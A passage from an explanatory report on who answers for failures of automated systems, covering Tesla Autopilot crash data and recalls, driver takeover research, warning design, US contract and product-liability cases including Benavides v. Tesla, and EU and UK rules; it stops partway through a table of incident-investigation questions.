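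A survey published in 2019 provides some direct evidence that names matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured first impressions, and owners presumably learn more once they use the car.

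California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a decision that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" to describe driver assistance was misleading and broke state law. According to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla then made the required changes and avoided a 30-day suspension of its manufacturer and dealer licences.

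Drivers probably learn more from the car's behaviour than from its name. When NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems, it found that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The rival systems paused their steering and resumed it afterwards. Tesla drivers therefore learn not to make the small corrections that can keep drivers of rival cars involved.

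The same design could also leave drivers unsure what the car was doing. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later.

### Whether drivers can take over in time

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. The agency had enough data on 109 of these 211 crashes to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19.

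Five seconds is shorter than it sounds. If a car travels at speed *v* towards something stationary that becomes visible *T* seconds ahead, and can brake at a rate *a*, the driver has

*T* − *v* / 2*a*

seconds to react before it is too late to stop. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), with braking of 7 metres per second squared, a hazard visible for five seconds leaves 2.9 seconds. That is plenty for a driver who is watching the road, but not for one who first has to look up and work out what is happening. With two seconds' visibility, even an instant reaction would only reduce the force of the crash.

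In 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had still met Tesla's pre-recall requirements for staying engaged, so the monitoring system had classified them as attentive.

These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who took over in time, so they can't show how often people fail to. To measure that, researchers need to put a group of drivers in the same situation, as a Swedish team led by Trent Victor did in test-track experiments published in 2018. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers were also told explicitly about the system's limits.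 Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A test track may encourage that belief, since people assume they will be kept safe there, so the rate on real roads could be lower. But the experiment is strong evidence that drivers can know a limit and still not act on it when they need to. It also shows a weakness in driver monitoring, since a camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they understand that they have to brake.

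Smart and colleagues call this the "handoff" problem. They quote a 2017 article reporting that Ford's engineers dozed off so often while supervising its self-driving cars that the company decided to skip Level 3. Trained people whose only job is to supervise also make mistakes, as a remote assistant at Waymo did.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States, covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. The company acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update intended to make the warnings more effective, strengthen the checks on drivers' attention and reduce confusion about which features were on.

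When it closed its investigation four months later, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes the gap to Autopilot doing much of the driving while checking only weakly that the driver was paying attention. The agency regarded the resulting misuse as foreseeable, and a company can't easily blame users for misuse it should have expected.

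On the same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, none with reported injuries, and notes that one part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA classified the crashes as nine frontal collisions, six losses of control on slippery roads and five cases in which drivers accidentally switched off the automated steering. Its testers had also covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began.

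Twenty crashes in the four months or so after the recall don't prove that the update failed. That is about five a month, whereas NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. But the comparison is unreliable because the later count was preliminary, included only cars that already had the update, and lacked a figure for the miles they had driven. The test with the covered camera is more informative, although it concerns only one condition.

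By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the vehicles, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This excellent completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention. The late visibility alerts that NHTSA found in Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving system raise a similar concern.

### Remove the hazard, prevent the use, then warn

Machinery designers follow a long-established order of preference, also set out in ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety. They first try to eliminate hazards through design, then guard against those that remain, and use warnings only for the risks left over. For an autonomous system, guarding often means preventing people from using it outside the tested conditions. Smart and colleagues similarly suggest that if a car is unpredictable on grass, its maker can design it to stay on the pavement,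 and may rely on a warning only if the risk is small enough.

| Hazard | Remove it | Prevent the use | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner catches hair | Stop the brush when it meets steady resistance | Run only when nobody is home | "Do not lie on the floor while it is cleaning" |
| Patriot clock error | Correct the arithmetic | Force a restart before 20 hours | "Restart every eight hours" |
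| Autopilot meets a crossing truck | Detect the truck and brake | Block Autopilot on roads with crossings | "Use only on controlled-access highways" |
| Surgical robot and an unsuitable patient | No complete fix | Hospital bars such patients from a surgeon's first solo cases | Tell the surgeon |

Warnings come last because they depend on several things going right. The user has to receive the warning, understand it, remember it when it matters and act on it in time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all four succeed only

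0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of the time. These are invented figures, but even a well-written warning will often leave a large share of the risk in place. A brush that stops by itself protects people who never opened the manual, as well as guests and children.

Tesla faced the choice in the third row of the table for years. It told drivers where to use Autosteer but did not reliably keep them from using it elsewhere. Joshua Brown died in 2016 on a highway with crossing traffic. In July 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a similar road in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid the crash.

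However, prevention can create its own hazards. A Patriot that restarted automatically after 20 hours might do so during an attack. American commanders had already refused to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared an unexpected shutdown. It would have been safer to display a countdown and let the crew choose when to restart. A car that switches off its automated steering at the edge of the permitted area also needs to give the driver enough notice to take over.

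The order of preference is also not the order in which to act. Corrected software takes days or months to arrive, and people keep using the system in the meantime. The procurer should therefore send a specific warning as soon as it learns of a dangerous limit, even if a fix is on the way. The Army sent a warning promptly but left out the number.

### When no warning can work

Smart and colleagues argue that if a procurer cannot give users an adequate warning, it must design the system to be safe whatever they do or "go back to the drawing board", and that it is at fault if it does neither. Elsewhere in the article, they say more cautiously that it "may be better" not to deploy such a system and that a procurer "might" be at fault for doing so.

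The takeover evidence supports the strong version when a car needs its driver to react within a second. Better wording won't help then, because the limit is human reaction time. Nor will it help bystanders. In March 2023 a Tesla on Autopilot seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. No warning in a manual or on a dashboard could have told the child to stay away from the car, so the protection had to come from the vehicle or its driver.

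But many warnings work for most people and fail for some, and the claim gives little guidance there. In the Swedish experiment, 72% of the drivers did avoid hitting the object. Whether to sell such a system should depend on how often it needs rescuing and on how many crashes it prevents. Suppose it meets *f* dangerous situations per million miles that it can't handle, drivers fail to rescue it in a share *r* of them, and it prevents *b* crashes per million miles that people would otherwise have had. It reduces the number of crashes only if

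*f* × *r* < *b*.

With *r* at 28% and one crash prevented per million miles, *f* must be below about 3.6 per million miles, or less than one such situation every 280,000 miles. The formula treats all crashes as equally serious, which they aren't, and *r* may rise as the system improves and drivers grow complacent. A maker should still be able to produce these three numbers before it relies on drivers as a safeguard.

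A second exception comes from medicine. American product law recognises some products as "unavoidably unsafe", meaning that nobody knows how to make them safe but their benefits justify selling them. The standard example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. The missile battery at Dhahran was arguably similar, since it had a known fault but withdrawing it during the war would have left Dhahran with less protection. However, the Washington court held that a maker can claim this exception only if it has warned properly.

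If people can't realistically follow the warning, the right default seems to be for the procurer to redesign the system, restrict it or keep it off the market. The exception is when the procurer can show that people, including those who never chose to use the system, are safer with it than without it.

### Who should bear the burden

Some critics object to warnings as such, because they shift responsibility from developers to users, who know much less about the product. The developer knows how a car's distance sensor works and what makes it fail. An ordinary driver doesn't, and is unlikely to notice the failure in time. A company can also print a warning mainly to defend itself in court, while everything else about the product encourages people to ignore it.

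This is a good objection to disclaimers and to warnings that require impossible vigilance, but it is much weaker where users control the risk. Only the household knows when someone is about to lie down on the floor. The Patriot crew could choose a quiet moment for a restart, and Taylor's surgeon could have chosen a thinner patient for a first solo operation. In these cases a warning gives users information they can act on, and withholding it would leave them worse off.

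Smart and colleagues would let fault shift to a user or procurer who ignores a clear warning against using a system in untested conditions, provided the warning was enough to let them avoid the harm. That condition suggests asking whether the user could recognise the situation, had a practical alternative and had enough time to take it. A driver who turns on Autopilot on a road with crossings would meet all three tests, but a driver whose camera is blinded by glare two seconds before a crash would not. Responsibility can also be shared, as a Florida jury decided in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025.

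The procurer still has to check that its warnings work, much as it tests the machine. It can give the text to people who resemble the eventual users, describe a situation and ask what they would do. Asking whether they understood is nearly useless, because most people will say yes. By the same calculation as in the intruder trials, if at least 28 of 30 people choose the right action, the procurer can be 95% confident that more than 80% of such users would choose it too, at least when they have time to think. A much smaller test would have been enough for the warning about "very long run times". The Army could have read the message to one Patriot crew and asked when they planned to restart.

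## Dividing responsibility by contract and by law

The developer and the procurer of a patrol robot can agree in advance who pays if it fails, but their contract binds only them. A night cleaner whom the robot runs over has to rely on the general law of accidents. That law and the contract often place the same loss on different parties, so the procurer can owe the cleaner compensation and then recover the money from the developer.

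### Who answers for a faulty requirement

A requirement can specify a system's design, such as "Fit a laser scanner at knee height", or its performance, such as "Detect at least 80% of lone intruders in the dark", which leaves the developer to decide how. In American public contracts, the party that made the choice generally bears the resulting loss. For example, if the procurer required the laser and the robot drives into a glass partition, the procurer bears the loss. The developer bears it if the procurer asked only for a robot that avoids obstacles and the developer chose the laser.

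The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *United States v. Spearin*. Spearin, a contractor, had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The government's plans required him to move part of a six-foot sewer and specified how to rebuild it, and he followed them. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst the sewer and flooded the site. A dam inside a connecting sewer had forced water into the six-foot sewer, and the drawings did not show the dam. Government officers knew that the sewers had overflowed before, but nobody had told Spearin.

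The Court held that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in those plans. General clauses telling the contractor to visit the site and check the drawings did not change this. A procurer who supplies a detailed design therefore can't rely on a general clause to make the developer responsible for defects in it.

The protection has limits. A contractor who notices an obvious error has to raise it before bidding, and a contractor who accepts a performance target usually takes the risk that it is hard to reach. Many specifications also mix the two kinds of requirement. The warehouse contract, for example, asks for a patrol rate of 2,000 square metres an hour and 80% detection, but that rate allows only about 13%. The developer could argue that the procurer caused the shortfall by dictating the speed. The procurer could reply that any competent developer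 would have checked the figures before signing. The procurer could avoid this dispute by specifying only the detection rate and letting the developer choose the speed.

It is less clear how courts would treat training data. A procurer that supplies 10,000 images of its staff and tells the developer to train the detector on them has arguably dictated part of the design. If all the images show people standing, the developer may build what the procurer ordered and still deliver a robot that misses anyone who crouches. The contract should state who is responsible for gaps in the data.

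Private buyers in America also have some protection under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted. A seller who knows the buyer's particular purpose, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement, makes an implied promise that the goods will suit that purpose. This gives the buyer a legal as well as a practical reason to describe the warehouse in detail. Sellers often disclaim the promise in writing, so the buyer should look for a disclaimer.

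### Contractors that followed approved specifications

Unlike *Spearin*, which concerns whether the owner or the contractor pays, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerns whether an injured person can sue the contractor at all. David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut.

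The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court added the duty to warn because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers they knew about. They might lose the order if they disclosed a danger, and could still use the defence if they didn't.

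The government contractor defence fits many autonomous systems badly. In Boyle v. United Technologies, the US Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. The government has then made no decision about the design of the escape hatch, so there is no government decision for the defence to protect. An army that buys a commercial drone with its standard vision software is in much the same position. A requirement to recognise 90% of vehicles also leaves the design to the developer, which makes it hard to argue that the government approved the particular flaw that caused an accident. Lower courts disagree about whether the defence covers civilian equipment.

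The duty to warn in *Boyle* also has a serious gap, because it covers only dangers that the supplier actually knew about. A developer that never tested its camera in dust doesn't know that dust blinds the camera, so it has nothing to disclose. Smart and colleagues would treat that ignorance as a failure in itself if an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. A procurer can close the gap with a contract that requires the developer to run the tests and disclose the results.

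### The clauses a procurer needs

The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which risks, as Goussac and Boulanin point out. They urge governments to publish their expectations of suppliers as concrete figures for error rates and confidence thresholds, with rules on documentation and testing. For the patrol robot, the main clauses might look like this:

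| Clause | What it should state | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error limits | At least 80% detection of lone intruders in the dark and at most one false alarm per 100 patrols, with the number of trials and the pass mark | The parties argue about the meaning of "reliable" after the first theft |
| Test access | All results, including failures, with dates and conditions, and a right to run unannounced trials | The buyer hears about 500 good nights and doesn't learn that all were Fridays |
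| Disclosure | Known limits before signing, and new ones within a few days of discovery, with numbers | The developer waits until a fix is ready |
| Updates | Notice of each change, a repeat of the acceptance trials, and a right to go back to the old version | A retrained detector loses an ability that the buyer relied on |
| Incident data | What the robot records, how long each party keeps it, and the buyer's right to read it without the developer's help | Only the party with most to lose can read the log |
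| Claims by outsiders | Who compensates injured people, and the insurance that backs the promise | A small developer promises to pay and can't |

The clause on updates is becoming more important. Goussac and Boulanin describe contracts for "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps changing the software, usually through a cloud platform. Older purchasing rules were written for a finished product that the buyer can test once. Under a service contract, the supplier may replace the version that passed the acceptance test within a month.

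Before adopting a new weapon, many states are obliged by treaty to review whether they can lawfully use it. Military contracts should also require the supplier to provide the documents for that review and to report any change to the weapon that might call for another review.

Public buyers can start from existing rules. A White House memorandum of April 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directs American civilian agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. For the Pentagon, Goussac and Boulanin cite a plan that calls for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring.

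In March 2025 a group of public-procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover topics such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. They are voluntary, and they leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A city that adds only these clauses to an order will have good documentation but no agreed standard that the system must meet to be accepted.

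A warehouse owner buying one robot can rarely negotiate every term that divides responsibility and will probably have to accept the seller's standard contract, which often limits the seller's liability to roughly the price paid. Such a buyer should concentrate on getting test results and incident logs, since these cost the seller little to provide.

### Negligence as a failure to test or explain

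Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused the harm. The failure is easy to describe when a band saw had no guard, but the maker of a learning system can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

Under Smart and colleagues' education theory of fault, developers and procurers have to test the system, tell each other its requirements and limits, and give end-users warnings they can follow. The injured person can then point to a more definite breach, either a missing test or a missing explanation.

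Suppose the patrol robot runs into a cleaner who is crouching in moonlight. Without having to explain the neural network, the cleaner's lawyer can show that nobody tested the robot on a crouching person in moonlight, that cleaners work every night where the robot patrols, and that the test would have taken an hour. If the procurer never told the developer about the cleaners, much of the fault moves from the developer to the procurer.

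Causation is still difficult to prove. The cleaner has to show that the test would probably have revealed the fault and that somebody would then have acted on it. A developer might reply that the robot stops for crouching people in 19 cases out of 20, so one test would probably have found nothing. The cleaner's lawyer would then need to argue that a reasonable developer would have run many more tests.

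Smart and colleagues suggest that the theory could be useful where courts divide fault between several parties by percentage, but they leave the details to later research. The theory remains a proposal, and a court could often reach the same result through existing law on defective designs and inadequate warnings.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In a 2014 article that Smart and colleagues quote, the law professor David Vladeck gave four reasons for applying it to the makers of driverless cars when nobody can establish fault. People hurt through no fault of their own deserve compensation. Makers can absorb the cost or spread it among customers through the price. Everyone saves the expense of litigating a question that may have no answer. And a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than a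 "quixotic search" for fault.

Suppose a company sells 10,000 robots that will cause five accidents, each costing the victim $100,000. A $200,000 test would lead to a fix that prevents three of them. The company would run the test under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, skipping it would be unreasonable and leave the company owing $300,000 for the three preventable accidents, and under strict liability the company would have to pay for every accident. The victims bear the $200,000 cost of the other two accidents under negligence, but the company bears it under strict liability and can recover it by charging $20 more per robot.

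Strict liability mainly makes the company pay for harm that reasonable testing doesn't prevent. It doesn't necessarily lead to more testing, but it does give the company a reason to look for cheap improvements that no court would have known about.

The best argument against strict liability is that it could discourage people from switching to safer machines. Human drivers usually pay only when they are at fault. If the operator of a driverless car has to pay for every injury the car causes, fares could rise enough to keep people in more dangerous cars with human drivers. This is a reason to apply strict liability cautiously to machines that are already safer than the people they replace, but the argument is weak for a robot vacuum cleaner.

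Vladeck also recognised a problem with making only the manufacturer pay. The driving software and the sensors may come from other companies, and failures in them can be impossible to detect. A manufacturer that has compensated a victim needs a contract that lets it recover the money from the supplier responsible.

In the United States, an injured person usually has to prove something close to fault, even under what lawyers call "strict products liability". Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, calls it a "zombie regime" that scholars have refuted many times. In most states, a person who claims that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is much the same inquiry as in negligence. Liability is truly strict for manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from its intended design, but that seldom helps with software because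 every copy is normally identical. There are other exceptions to the need to prove fault, such as the Washington court's rule on warnings in *Taylor*.

### Inferring fault without finding the faulty code

Casey thinks the difficulty of proving fault is exaggerated. Courts have long allowed people to infer negligence from the accident itself, under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not know what had happened inside. The judge held that the fall alone was evidence of negligence. Casey compares a robot's code to the inside of the warehouse. Similarly, people who sued Toyota over cars that accelerated by themselves did not have to identify a faulty line of software.

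Robots also record much more than warehouses do. Casey reviews California's reports of at least 120 accidents involving automated test cars between 2014 and September 2018, 86 of which happened while the car was driving itself. The automated system was at fault in two of the 86, and investigators assigned blame in every case.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the companies file these reports themselves and blame is easy to assign when a human driver runs into the back of a stationary car. Casey also describes a harder case. In December 2017, a Cruise car travelling at 12 mph in San Francisco began to change lanes, aborted the manoeuvre, and clipped a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed the motorcyclist, who sued and blamed the car. Even with a log of where both vehicles were at each moment, people can still disagree about what the car should have done.

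The inference is strongest when the accident almost never happens to a sound machine. A car that drives into a plainly visible truck probably qualifies. A patrol robot that misses one intruder does not, because the specification allows it to miss one in five. Suppose one robot in ten is faulty and detects only half of intruders, while the rest detect 80%. After a single miss, the chance that the robot is faulty is

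(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 22%.

Civil courts generally require more than 50%. After three misses in a row, if the misses are independent, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.5³) / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 63%.

The owner therefore needs the robot's whole record as well as the log from that night, and preferably the records of similar robots. Even then, the calculation shows only that the robot was faulty. The owner still has to work out whether the developer or the procurer made the mistake.

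Courts also limit when juries may infer negligence. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because jurors were told they could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise. The crash involved no automation, but a company defending a robot would surely cite the ruling.

### The responsibility gap

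The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in 2004. A developer doesn't choose each action of a system that has learned its own behaviour, and often can't predict what it will do. The user may have even less control and knowledge, so it can seem that nobody deserves blame.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many engineers, suppliers, managers and regulators contribute to a system that it is hard to say who was responsible for the outcome. They argue that leaving responsibility unclear makes it harder to learn from mistakes and can expose people to unfair blame, including operators who could not have prevented the accident. They therefore reject the view that unclear responsibility may be welcome because it spares individuals such blame.

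Their alternative is to ask who is answerable. A person is answerable for a decision if others can properly ask them to justify it, and their justification may show that they deserve no blame. This seems a better starting point. Somebody at Uber decided that the car should wait a second before braking hard, and somebody in the Patriot office decided not to define "very long". Each can explain their decision, though neither controlled the machine at the time of the accident.

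Seen this way, the gap is much narrower than the philosophical argument suggests, but it doesn't disappear. If the parties tested sensibly and disclosed what they found, and the system still failed in a way nobody could have anticipated, it would be wrong to blame anyone. Under strict liability, the victim can still recover the cost of medical bills without anyone being found at fault.

### Whether records become a shield

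If fault means failing to test and explain, a company might protect itself by producing a lot of paperwork. Smart and colleagues give this worry some support when they write that formal testing provides concrete evidence of due diligence, and that a developer with sufficiently representative test data can claim to have dealt with all foreseeable risks. Ryan and colleagues expect lawyers to use safety cases after an accident, and argue that where liability depends on fault, it would be unreasonable to hold someone liable who had diligently followed good practice. They also admit there is little agreement on what good practice is for machine learning.

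Test records protect a company only for the conditions it tested. Records of tests on 500 moonless Fridays prove that the developer worked hard, but also that nobody tested the robot in moonlight. In court, the two sides will argue over whether the tests were representative, and the other side can bring its own expert.

Following common industry practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

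The greater danger may be that companies avoid keeping records. A memo that records a known hazard is very damaging evidence against a company if nobody acted on it, so a cautious lawyer may advise engineers not to write such memos. If fault is judged from records, the rules therefore need to penalize missing ones. Contracts can do this by treating an undelivered test result as a failed test. Recent European and British laws do it in other ways.

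### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV and had no connection to Tesla or its warnings.

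Fortune (2025) reports that the victims' side sued McGee separately and settled. In the case against Tesla, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two claims before the trial, one alleging a manufacturing defect and the other alleging that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what the car could do. The law firm WSHB, writing from a defence lawyer's point of view, explains that the misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty to support it.

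The claims about design and warnings went to the jury. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court reasoned that a jury could find the design defective because drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle. The jury could do so without finding a programming error. The plaintiffs largely argued that Tesla had set a limit on where to use the system and had not enforced it.

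In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left most of the fault with McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The split of fault matters even more when the driver sues. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that a driver with this share of the fault would have recovered nothing in most states. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, so the verdict is a weaker guide to Tesla's total liability than its size suggests.

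The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business associations have asked the appeals court to reverse it. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It lists three features that the plaintiffs said were missing: a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None was standard at the time, and Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product.

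The objection to automatic braking is sound, because a car that braked for everything beside the road would also brake when there was no danger and might cause crashes behind it. The objection to blocking Autopilot is weaker, because Tesla's own instructions restricted its steering feature to controlled-access highways and a block doesn't cause false braking. It is harder to say whether a block would have helped. McGee might have reached for the phone anyway, though a driver without automated steering has more reason to look up quickly.

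The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, so the result may depend on which compensation figure is used. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, less than the jury awarded, while three times the victims' total losses is about $387 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment.

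In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and in August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI and cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

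The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it meets its specification. In software engineering, a program is "correct" if it does what the specification requires (Lerch, 2023, *All Agents Created Equal?*). A vacuum cleaner that correctly follows a specification that doesn't mention people can still be legally defective.

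Several rules make proof easier for the claimant. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, so keeping poor records is risky. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

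The company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. If it failed to test for a discoverable defect, it can't rely on its own ignorance, though it might under *Boyle*. EU countries may restrict the defence. The company also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates that safety requires.

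Lerch suggests that the 2022 draft could have the side effect of favouring machine learning over explicitly coded rules, even though machine learning is harder to predict. A company that codes explicit rules can be expected to get them right, but courts may tolerate some errors from machine learning because it only approximates the desired behaviour. A court could avoid this by judging how the whole product behaves, whichever method produced it.

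The directive would also change how much the maker owes the victim in a case like *Benavides*. A maker's liability to the victim does not fall because a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. The maker would owe the full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. It could not use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover damage to property used solely for business, so a warehouse company whose robot destroys its stock would still need a contract that covers the loss.

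### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any accident. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system in its work. A company that sells patrol robots would be a provider, and a warehouse owner who uses them would be a deployer.

For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, test the system, keep technical documentation, and give deployers instructions that include its accuracy and the foreseeable conditions in which it may be dangerous. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that changes the system substantially, or puts its own name on it, can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

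The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Military systems fall outside the Act, and cars and aircraft mostly follow separate legislation. The Act provides for fines but gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help them prove fault in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

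### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road. Every authorised self-driving car must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that answers for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on. If the car signals that person to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. Cars without anyone ready to take over need a licensed operator.

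The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Responsible companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car drives itself when it doesn't. Warning failures like those regulators found at Tesla could therefore lead to prosecution in Britain.

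An earlier law, passed in 2018, governs compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. This spares the victim a technical dispute and leaves it to two companies that can afford experts. The insurer may refuse a policyholder's own claim if the policyholder failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

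### Who usually answers for each failure

Courts and statutes rarely use the four categories of failure, so the table below gives only the likely starting point in a dispute. Contract rules decide how the developer and the procurer divide the cost, but an injured outsider can often sue either or both.

| Failure | Party usually answerable | Facts that shift responsibility | Governing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
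| Sensing: the robot takes a crouching cleaner for equipment | Developer | The procurer dictated the sensor, or used the robot outside conditions the developer had disclosed | Between the parties, *Spearin* and the contract's error limits. For outsiders, US design-defect law or the EU directive |
| Translation: the rules leave out people who cross away from a crosswalk | Procurer for a missing goal or exception, developer for faulty rules or code | The developer knew of the gap and kept quiet, or the procurer approved the precise rule after a full explanation | Between the parties, the split between design and performance requirements. For outsiders, design-defect law, subject to *Boyle* for US military equipment |
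| Testing: nobody tried the robot in moonlight | Developer | The procurer concealed a use or refused to pay for a necessary test, or no reasonable test would have found the fault | Negligence, the contract's testing clauses, and the EU defence based on the state of knowledge |
| Warning: nobody passes on a known limit | Developer towards the procurer, procurer towards the end-user | The user ignored a clear warning that they could have followed. This doesn't defeat a bystander's claim if the design was also defective | Product-warning law, the duty to disclose in *Boyle*, and the EU AI Act's rules on instructions once they apply |

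## Tracing an incident to a failure and a responsible party

After an accident, the developer tends to blame the operator, the operator tends to blame a confusing screen, and the procurer tends to blame a requirement that no one remembers approving. Before choosing between these explanations, an investigator can ask five questions in a fixed order, first about the machine and then, once its role is clear, about the people.

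### Five questions and the records they need

| Question | Records to secure | Failure it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sensors register? | Raw camera, radar and laser data with times, and video from somebody else's camera | Sensing |
| What did the software make of it? | The exact software version, its labels and predictions, its planned path, and the rule or score behind the action | Translation, or sensing if the label was wrong |
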